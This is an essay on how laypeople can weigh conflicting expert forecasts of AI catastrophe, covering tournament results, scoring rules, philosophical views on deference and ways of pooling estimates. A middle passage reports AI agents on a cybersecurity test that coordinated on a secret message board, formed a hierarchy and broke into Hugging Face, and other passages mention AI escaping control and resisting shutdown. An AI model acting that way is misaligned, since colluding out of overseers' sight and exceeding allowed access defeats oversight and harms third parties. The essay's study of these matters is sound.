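Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by events. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

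Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format too. One had a dozen or so teammates whom he knew mostly as anonymous usernames. Feedback on his forecasts often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. But the institute's later adversarial collaboration gave opponents much more contact, and it hardly brought their views closer either.

The specialists' 3% may not represent specialists in general. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, as had 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about extinction is common in that movement.

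### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. These included AI systems' results on four tests, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
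| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more, but across all 38 questions they were about equally accurate. The specialists did worse on some other subjects. For example, they expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50.

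Laypeople have little reason to follow any one member of either group. Individual forecasters could not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, and it may have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

### What the expert panel has predicted since

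*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. The experts in it have continued to underestimate AI. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The size of the jump is therefore unreliable, but the median forecast was still about five years late.

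Much the same happened in the spring of 2026. The evaluation organisation METR measures the longest software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, in hours of skilled human work. The median expert in the survey expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

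Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows people changing their minds. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the same participants raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more, went from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts went from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups narrowed. A layperson who still discounts superforecasters for their 2022 views is judging opinions that many of them have since revised.

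Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months took between six and 18. The people with the most obvious financial motive therefore had the best record, so anyone who dismissed their forecasts because of that motive alone has reason to reconsider. But the score covers a single period of fast progress, when leaders who always predict fast progress would look good. Todd also scored his own forecasts, and judged them better than most.

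### Two forecasters and three events

The usual way to score forecasts like these is the *Brier score*. It is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose forecasters A and B gave probabilities for three AI developments, and the first and third happened:

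| Event | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Happened | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Two | Did not happen | 10% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Three | Happened | 30% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.18 | 0.51 |

B was slightly better on event two but did worse overall than someone who had always said 50%. If the events were independent, these outcomes would have a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 21.6%, under A's forecasts and 0.2 × 0.98 × 0.05, or about 1%, under B's. The outcomes are therefore about 22 times as likely under A's forecasts as under B's, a figure known as the likelihood ratio.

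Multiplying gives someone who had trusted A and B equally odds of 22 to 1 in A's favour, but only if the events are independent, and events in AI rarely are. If the first event is that models pass a hard programming test and the third is that they write most of a company's code, both depend on how fast models improve. The calculation then counts B's one mistake, about speed, twice.

A reader can correct for this by asking what each forecaster would have said about event three after learning that event one had happened. B, seeing that progress was faster than he thought, might have raised his 5% to 20%, and A might have gone from 30% to 35%. Event three then favours A by 35 to 20, or 1.75, instead of the 30 to 5, or 6, in the first calculation. Multiplying 1.75 by the ratios for event one (80 to 20, or 4) and event two (90 to 98, or 0.92) gives about 6.4. If event three had been bound to follow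 from event one, it would have added no evidence, and the combined ratio would be about 3.7.

The same correction applies to the tournament. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four AI outcomes, then multiplying the results, gives about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But multiplying treats the outcomes as independent, and a model that reasons better will tend to do better at maths problems, exams and reading. If the four questions amounted to one, the ratio would be between 2 and 4 to 1.

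### From the speed of progress to catastrophe

A reader who has properly checked the experts' past predictions may trust A more about the speed of AI progress. She still can't assume that A is right about catastrophe, which depends on whether people could control advanced AI and how governments would react. The *transfer problem* is that skill at one kind of prediction may not carry over to another. Forecasts of extinction can never be scored, so she can't check A's record on them directly.

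The tournament provided a partial test of whether laypeople could use forecasters' short-run accuracy to decide whose estimates of long-run risks to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of those risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not clearly favor higher or lower estimates. With only 38 scored questions, the analysis could have missed a weak correlation.

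Extinction forecasts are also hard to test because the probabilities are so small. A researcher can check whether someone's 70% forecasts are calibrated by collecting 100 of them and counting how many came true, but checking one-in-a-million forecasts would take millions of them. People without practice have little sense of such small numbers. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the total risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 30 million. In 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find.

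An expert's record of predicting the speed of AI progress still has some bearing on the risk of catastrophe. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a definition that excludes a loss of control in which people survive. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A reader who accepts both figures, ignores anything in between, and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If A's record persuades her that the chance of rapid progress is 50%, her estimate rises to 6%. That is a real change, but her estimate still depends mostly on the 2% and the 10%, which nobody has tested.

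The same problem applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but says researchers need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. The institute has started publishing AI models' own estimates of catastrophic risk, beginning with *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). An excellent record on elections doesn't test those estimates, whether they come from an AI model or a superforecaster.

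### Predictions that events can test

People who fear catastrophe can answer that their argument is testable before any extinction, because its earlier steps produce predictions about the next few years. For instance, if advanced AI tends to pursue aims that people can't correct, weaker systems should sometimes evade their controls first. A record of such predictions would be more relevant to the risk of catastrophe than scores on maths tests.

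*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines five warning levels. At level 0 nobody has seen signs that AI is escaping control, and at level 1 the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2. The title claims that a prediction came true, but the warning levels have no dates or probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Similarly, a Platformer journalist remarked that several scenarios had become real since Ajeya Cotra, now a METR researcher, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described them to him three years earlier. Cotra and Toner deserve credit for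 that, but how much depends on what else they warned of that hasn't happened.

A prediction can help us choose between two experts only if they gave it different probabilities. When the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If such an event happens, the likelihood ratio between them will be only 1.1, so even a terrible accident would hardly show which group to believe. A better test, though again one about the speed of AI progress, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The tournament's specialists gave this a 9% chance and its superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly.

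A forecaster who correctly predicts an early step may still be wrong about later ones. An agent's escape from a test shows that a developer's controls can fail, but it doesn't establish whether a far more capable agent could overpower every government. The forecaster who predicted the escape has no track record on that second question.

### What one vivid case does

Without a record to consult, people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. They have no past AI catastrophe to recall. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They argue that extinction by AI feels abstract because nobody has experienced anything like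 it. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they measured which themes might spur people to act. A theme that did poorly may still be one that people believe.

Something a little like it happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test and some of them broke into Hugging Face. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR (2026) investigated without payment from OpenAI, focusing on 7 to 13 July. With the research group Redwood Research, it found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a secret message board and organised themselves into a hierarchy. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

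The focus-group company Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time. It ran two rounds of *dial tests*, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each passage. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in.

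According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the break-in before, and many were horrified. They compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

This is the closest thing to a test of whether people respond to who gives a warning, but it is a weak one. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. The second script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people stupider with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious was also looking for the most persuasive case for regulation, not checking whether participants ended up with accurate beliefs.

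Still, the participants had a decent reason to prefer the incident. An executive might give a warning whether or not the danger is real, but a break-in that outside investigators have documented doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate and evade their developer's controls, but the script used it to support a broader claim. According to Axios, the agents were looking for ways to beat the test, which is very different from trying to harm humanity.

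A vivid case also doesn't show what experts had predicted, which a layperson needs to know to judge their records. If she hears about the Hugging Face incident, she can look up what experts said before July 2026. She should lose some trust in a sceptic who called it nearly impossible for agents to cooperate against their controls, because that sceptic was badly wrong. She has no reason yet to lose trust in one who expected escapes like this and thought people would contain them.

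## Combining the evidence into a degree of belief

A layperson who has looked into the experts on AI catastrophe will know something about each one's expertise, incentives and past predictions. The layperson then has to combine this evidence into one degree of belief, and philosophers disagree about whether ordinary people can do that well.

### Can laypeople judge experts at all?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, thinks laypeople can assess scientific testimony with a high school education and a web search. She ranks speakers on eight levels, from laypeople up through scientists in other fields to researchers active in the field and then its leaders, whose prizes and positions anyone can look up. She then marks down people who have conflicts of interest, have a history of misleading statements, or won't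 answer criticism. Even a reader who can't follow the science can see the last fault. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim.

Elizabeth Anderson's method works well on climate change, her own test case. A petition of American sceptics listed 31,072 signers, but when Scientific American sampled 30 of those who claimed a doctorate in climate science, it found one active researcher. The method works less well for AI. Her ranking of experts can't separate Hinton from LeCun, and conflicts of interest count against nearly everybody. Her check on whether experts answer criticism works best. A reader can see whether someone who calls the danger science fiction has ever replied to the argument from instrumental convergence, and whether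 someone who predicts doom has replied to the point that language models learn from human writing. But Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement where experts have reached no consensus, so her method doesn't tell them what to believe about AI catastrophe.

Neil Levy (2018), in *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment*, replies that people can copy the signs of expertise because those signs are so well known. The American College of Pediatricians sounds as if it represents American children's doctors, but a small group founded it to promote socially conservative views, and the much larger body is the American Academy of Pediatrics. Drug companies and the publisher Elsevier produced promotional publications that looked like peer-reviewed journals. A practised debater can raise more points than an opponent has time to answer, a tactic called the Gish gallop.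 Even consensus is ambiguous, because experts would also appear to agree if universities and journals shut dissenters out. Laypeople know that such things happen, and Levy thinks it unreasonable to expect them to identify the reliable sources.

Few well-known commentators on AI catastrophe are impostors, so his point about consensus matters most. Safety researchers may agree only because of who joins the field, and machine-learning professors only because of what their departments reward.

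A credential that people sometimes fake is still evidence of expertise. If 90% of real experts and 30% of pretenders have a credential, seeing it triples the odds that its holder is an expert. Better fakes push this multiplier down towards 1, but it reaches 1 only when pretenders have the credential as often as experts do. So Levy gives good reasons to put less weight on credentials, but weaker reasons to ignore them.

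His later work comes closer to this. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, accused him of calling it rational to defer uncritically to whomever one's community treats as an authority, which would excuse groupthink. Their example was a doomsday cult whose leader explains away a failed prophecy. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, answered that people do check a speaker's competence and motives, and that they should. But he rejects the rule of heavily discounting anyone who seems to be explaining away a failure, since climate sceptics accuse scientists of doing that when the scientists say "climate change" rather than "global warming". He thinks a layperson who believes she has caught the experts in a mistake should be very slow to trust that belief, and should consult other experts first. This is sound advice when most experts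 agree, but in the AI dispute she will always find a qualified person to confirm that the other side has made a mistake.

### Equally good experts

In 2020 Levy and Savulescu considered a dispute much closer to this one. Modelling by Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, had strongly influenced Britain's response to COVID-19. Ioannidis, who is at least as eminent, urged a lighter response. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* weighs three options for an outsider: judge the argument personally, split the difference, or work out which expert is more reliable. Levy and Savulescu think the first is the worst, and that the third fails because prizes, independence and past record don't show which man is more reliable.

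Levy and Savulescu separate confidence from action when they discuss splitting the difference between experts. Someone who hears two equally good experts disagree can sensibly hold a view with middling confidence, but a compromise policy may be worse than either expert's. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient needs antibiotics, both may think that half the dose would be worse than the full dose or none. Levy and Savulescu conclude that the least bad course for governments is to follow the established scientific advisers while experts from other fields keep questioning them. A government that tried this with AI catastrophe would first have to decide which disciplines should supply the advisers, and private citizens have no advisers of their own.

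### Thinking for oneself

The philosopher Michael Huemer doubts that laypeople should weigh the arguments at all. His paper *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) compares adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgement, and assessing the evidence oneself. An instrument that gives the right reading 80% of the time is a better choice than one that does so 60% of the time, even if the second is one's own eyes. When the experts agree, a layperson who thinks the matter through either reaches their conclusion and gains nothing, or reaches a different one and is probably wrong. When they disagree, Huemer advises her to suspend judgement, because if people who know more can't settle the question, she probably can't either. He makes an exception for questions that are easy enough to settle but that many experts are too biased to examine properly. Levy (2022), in *Do your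 own research!*, adds that lay research can improve a person's understanding of a subject, even though expert testimony is a much more reliable way to reach the truth.

In *Me vs Huemer*, the economist David Friedman defends thinking for oneself. One of his reasons is that an expert's knowledge rarely covers the whole of a controversial question. A climatologist can predict temperatures but has no special knowledge of how they will affect an economy. Another is that laypeople can spot a bad argument without technical training. For example, someone might cite the higher murder rate in states with the death penalty as proof that it doesn't deter, without considering that high murder rates may lead states to adopt it. He also points out that if everyone deferred to experts, partisans would have a strong incentive to fight over who counts as one. Huemer replied that thinking for oneself suits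 Friedman and a few others like him, but that most people would do it badly.

Friedman's first reason fits AI catastrophe very well. No expert covers every step, so someone has to put the steps together, and a careful layperson can do some of that. Judging the steps themselves is harder. The newcomers at the Harvard event became more worried after an hour with Soares, and might have become less worried after an hour with an equally able sceptic. A person whose opinion depends on whom she happened to hear first is a poor instrument in Huemer's sense.

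Huemer's advice to suspend judgement works for a yes-or-no belief but is less helpful for a probability. A voter who must decide whether to support a costly AI treaty will act as if the risk were either high enough to justify it or too low, even if she says she has suspended judgement.

### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher at the University of Oklahoma, argues that people should sometimes defer completely to an authority. Baril sets out her *preemption thesis* in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book. The thesis holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons for or against a claim, rather than being weighed alongside them, when she judges as carefully as she can that she will do better by believing the authority than by working it out herself. A thermometer can be an authority in this sense, since people don't average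 its reading with their own guess.

Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, explains that the replaced reasons still support a person's other beliefs, on matters where the authority has no special standing.

The philosopher Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that replacement gives bad results, especially when both parties lean the same way. For example, a doctor may be 80% sure that a patient's rash is harmless, while the patient remembers an identical rash that healed on its own, which the doctor doesn't know about. The patient should then be more than 80% sure, but replacement leaves her at 80%.

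The harder problem for AI is that the authorities disagree. If Hinton's belief should replace a listener's own reasons, so should LeCun's. According to Charity Anderson's *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief* (2014), Zagzebski's answer is to go with whatever one trusts most when thinking as conscientiously as possible. Anderson finds this surprisingly thin, since people who disagree often don't know what the most conscientious response would be. She also suspects that it encourages people to stick to beliefs they already hold strongly.

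Preemption makes more sense for one narrow claim at a time. If the people who run shutdown tests agree that a certain model resisted being switched off, a layperson has nothing to add. Preemption also gives her some protection against her own disbelief. In *Preemptive Authority*, Thomas Grundmann argues that an expert judgement can sound outrageous and still be true. A resemblance to the plot of *Terminator* is therefore a poor reason to reject a warning of extinction, though Grundmann allows laypeople other grounds for rejecting some outrageous claims.

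### Calibrated deference

What remains is a middle course, *calibrated deference*, which means giving each expert's opinion as much weight as the evidence of that expert's reliability warrants. It asks less of a layperson than judging the arguments, and it still gives her an answer when the authorities conflict. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix one event and one date, and use only estimates of that event by that date.
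2. List the experts, including some whose conclusions are unwelcome.
3. Put experts who rely on the same sources into one group, so that ten people repeating one argument don't count ten times.
4. Give each group a weight according to its relevant expertise, its motives and its forecasting record, before looking at the numbers if possible.
5. Combine, or *pool*, the estimates by a stated rule.
6. Repeat the calculation with other weights that a reasonable person might have chosen.
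7. Report the range of results.

Here are four invented estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100, with the same figures written as odds:

| Expert | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at an AI company | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Safety researcher at a university | 5% | 1 to 19 |
| Professional forecaster | 0.4% | 1 to 249 |
| Professor of machine learning | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 |

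The simplest rule is to average the four probabilities, which gives 3.9%. The main alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the fourth root of 9 × 19 × 249 × 9,999. The result is about 144, and odds of 1 to 144 correspond to a probability of 0.7%.

### Why the two rules differ

The plain average measures differences in percentage points, so it depends almost entirely on the two highest estimates, which contribute 3.75 of its 3.85 points. If the professor had said one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the average would still be 3.85%. Averaging logarithms measures differences as multiples. The forecaster's estimate is 40 times the professor's, while the safety researchers' estimates differ by a factor of two, so the professor's figure lowers the result substantially.

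The case for the plain average is clearest when a person thinks one expert has the right number but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, describes someone who knows nothing about the subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If each figure is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. Averaging the log odds would give 3.2%, which is too low. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that simple averaging often beats more sophisticated methods, because those tend to fit chance patterns in past data.

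Averaging log odds works better than a plain average when someone gives a very low estimate because of something they know. Suppose two people are looking for a lost passport. One has searched the desk and puts the chance that it is there at 1%, while the other hasn't looked and says 30%. The plain average is 15.5%, which seems too high for a desk that somebody has just searched. Averaging the log odds gives about 6%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes this method as averaging the experts' evidence. In its example, estimates of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3%, compared with a plain average of 25%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, averaging log odds typically does better than the plain average on real forecasting data. But the transfer problem applies to pooled forecasts too.

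In the AI dispute, the professor's 0.01% should pull the result down if he knows the arguments for danger and can say where they fail. If he is one of the many who have never encountered them, his figure is a guess, and the logarithmic rule gives it far too much influence unless his weight is small.

Each rule also fails a consistency test that sounds like common sense. With plain averaging, the result depends on whether we update on new evidence before or after averaging. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, updating each of the four estimates and then averaging gives 12.4%, but averaging first and then updating gives 13.8%. Logarithmic pooling gives 2.7% either way, but it can change a total that the experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives extinction a 9% chance and permanent disempowerment a 1% chance, and a second gives the reverse. Both put the chance of one or the other at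 10%. Pooling the log odds for each outcome separately gives about 3% each, so the total falls to about 6%, while the plain average keeps it at 10%.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that no formula can pass both tests. It also reports the defence that a pooled figure needn't behave like a person's belief, because it isn't any one person's belief. A layperson can't use that defence, because she wants to adopt the figure as her own belief. Her best course is to calculate the figure both ways and see how much the choice of formula matters.

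### Changing the weights

The two safety researchers have read the same papers and worked with the same people, so step 3 puts them in one group. The table shows both rules under four sets of weights. The pair counts as 7.5% in the averages and 7.1% in the log odds.

| Weights: safety pair / forecaster / professor | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 25 / 25 (each person counts equally) | 3.9% | 0.7% |
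| 33 / 33 / 33 (each group counts equally) | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 (the professor doesn't know the arguments) | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 (the forecaster has the best record) | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Counting the pair as one group cuts the second rule's answer by more than half, and giving the professor less weight more than doubles it. The choice of rule matters at least as much, since the plain average is three to eight times the second rule's answer in every row.

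A layperson who did all this might report a chance of roughly 0.3% to 5%. That range is wide, with the top about 15 times the bottom, but the expert estimates she started from differed by a factor of a thousand. Her range covers only the choices she tried, and the true risk could easily lie outside it if all four experts share a blind spot.

She might also add her own impression of the arguments to the list. Huemer would give it less weight than a typical expert's and warns that people tend to give their own impressions too much. With only four experts, even a tenth of the total weight would be generous.

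### How the calculation goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to choose the expert who agrees with you and treat that as deference. In the example, this would let one reader believe 10% and another 0.01%, each quoting a qualified person. A reader who has done this will usually end up with a pooled figure very close to her original estimate. She can check for this by setting the weights again from the experts' biographies alone.

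Some people conclude from the experts' disagreement that nobody knows anything. They then put the probability of catastrophe at zero, because they think an unproven danger isn't worth considering, or at 50%, because it will either happen or not. None of the four experts gave either number. The 50% answer also contradicts itself when applied to several outcomes. Extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and neither of these can't each have a 50% chance, because only one of them can happen. People who reason this way would give the same number even if every expert's estimate were ten times higher, so the experts' estimates aren't affecting their answer.

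Splitting the difference uses only the highest and lowest expert estimates. The midpoint between 10% and 0.01% is about 5%, and the forecaster's estimate has no effect on it. The method also rewards exaggeration. If the most worried researcher had said 90%, the midpoint would have been 45%, so a campaigner on either side can move the public's estimate by announcing a more extreme one.

One extreme estimate can also determine the result of a proper pool. The plain average is more sensitive to very high estimates, and the average of log odds to very low ones. Raising the highest estimate from 10% to 90% takes the plain average from 3.9% to 24%, but the average of log odds only from 0.7% to 2%. Lowering the professor's estimate to one in a million leaves the plain average at about 3.9% and cuts the average of log odds to 0.2%. If he gives extinction a probability of exactly zero, the log-odds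 rule produces a pooled probability of zero, however worried everyone else is.

A single expert can have a large effect on the average, which is a real danger with AI because even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far apart. Recalculating the average with each expert left out in turn shows how much each one affects it. Without the professor, the average of log odds rises from 0.7% to 2.8%. When one person makes that much difference, it is worth finding out what he knows before relying on the result.

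### What to do about it

A probability doesn't settle which policies to support. The standard test says that a measure is worth its cost if

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose that compulsory safety tests would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction. Suppose also that we value the loss at $1 million for each of eight billion people, ignoring everyone who might be born later. The total is $8,000 trillion. The most that each person should be willing to see the world spend on the tests is then:

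| Probability of extinction | Value of the tests |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 billion |
| 0.7% | $560 billion |
| 3.9% | $3.1 trillion |
| 10% | $8 trillion |

If the tests cost $100 billion, people who estimate the probability at 0.7% and at 3.9% should both support them, so they don't need to settle which figure is right. If the tests cost $5 billion, even the professor should support them. The disagreement matters for a measure that costs $1 trillion, because the break-even probability is 1.25%, which is between the two pooled figures. A layperson with a range of 0.3% to 5% can support the cheaper measures with some confidence but should be unsure about the expensive one.

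The share of risk that a pause in AI development would remove is as hard to estimate as the probability of catastrophe, and it can be negative. If one country paused and a less careful country took the lead, the pause could add to the risk, and a higher probability of catastrophe would then make the pause look worse. Two people who both put the probability at 10% can therefore disagree completely about a pause. A partial pause that slowed only the most cautious companies might be worse than either a full pause or none.

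Caution alone can't decide the question either. Levy and Savulescu noticed that the *precautionary principle*, roughly the advice to avoid any option that might lead to grave harm, supported lockdowns if one assumed that the virus was very deadly, and opposed them if one feared a devastating recession more. AI raises a similar difficulty, because stopping development might prevent a catastrophe or might delay medicines that would save millions of people. The test has to count that delay as a harm of stopping.

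### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Critics of this kind of reasoning say that a large enough loss will justify anything. Some philosophers count everyone who might live in the future as well as people alive today, which makes the loss from extinction far larger. If that is ten thousand trillion people, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 10,000 lives, more than most hospitals save. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue by Nick Bostrom named after a puzzle of Yudkowsky's, illustrates the absurdity. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a much larger sum the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the deal look good.

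Defenders of action on AI reply that 0.7%, or about 1 in 145, isn't tiny. Americans wear seat belts against a risk of dying on the road of roughly 1 in 8,000 a year. This answers the charge for the risk as a whole, but less well for a particular measure. The tests in the example would have a chance of preventing extinction of 0.7% times one hundredth, or about 1 in 14,000, and one citizen's letter to a politician would have a far smaller effect. But people do act on small chances when a benefit is spread over many others, as when they vote, so a small individual contribution isn't in itself a sign of Pascal's mistake.

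Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men don't worry about. That is also the professor's estimate, so Buffon's rule would nearly let him dismiss the question while everyone else had to face it. But whether a danger falls below the limit depends on how one divides it up. A 0.7% chance of extinction might consist of 100 different routes with a chance of 0.007% each, and someone who ignored each route would ignore the whole 0.7%. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that refusing to let tiny chances of enormous value decide the matter has consequences harder to accept than letting them do so.

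A better answer to the mugger is that his promises should become less believable as they grow. Anyone can easily name a larger number, so a reward ten times as big may deserve less than a tenth of the credence. The stakes are also vast on both sides of the AI question. AI might end humanity's future or greatly improve it, and a person who multiplies the probability of one outcome by trillions of future lives has to do the same for the other.

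The practical defence is to check whether a case for action still holds without counting trillions of future people. The $100 billion tests are worth their cost at 0.7% when only living people count, and they still would be if they removed only a fifth as much risk as hoped. A proposal that is worth its cost only after someone adds ten thousand trillion future people depends on a number nobody can check, and a layperson has good reason to treat it like the mugger's proposal.
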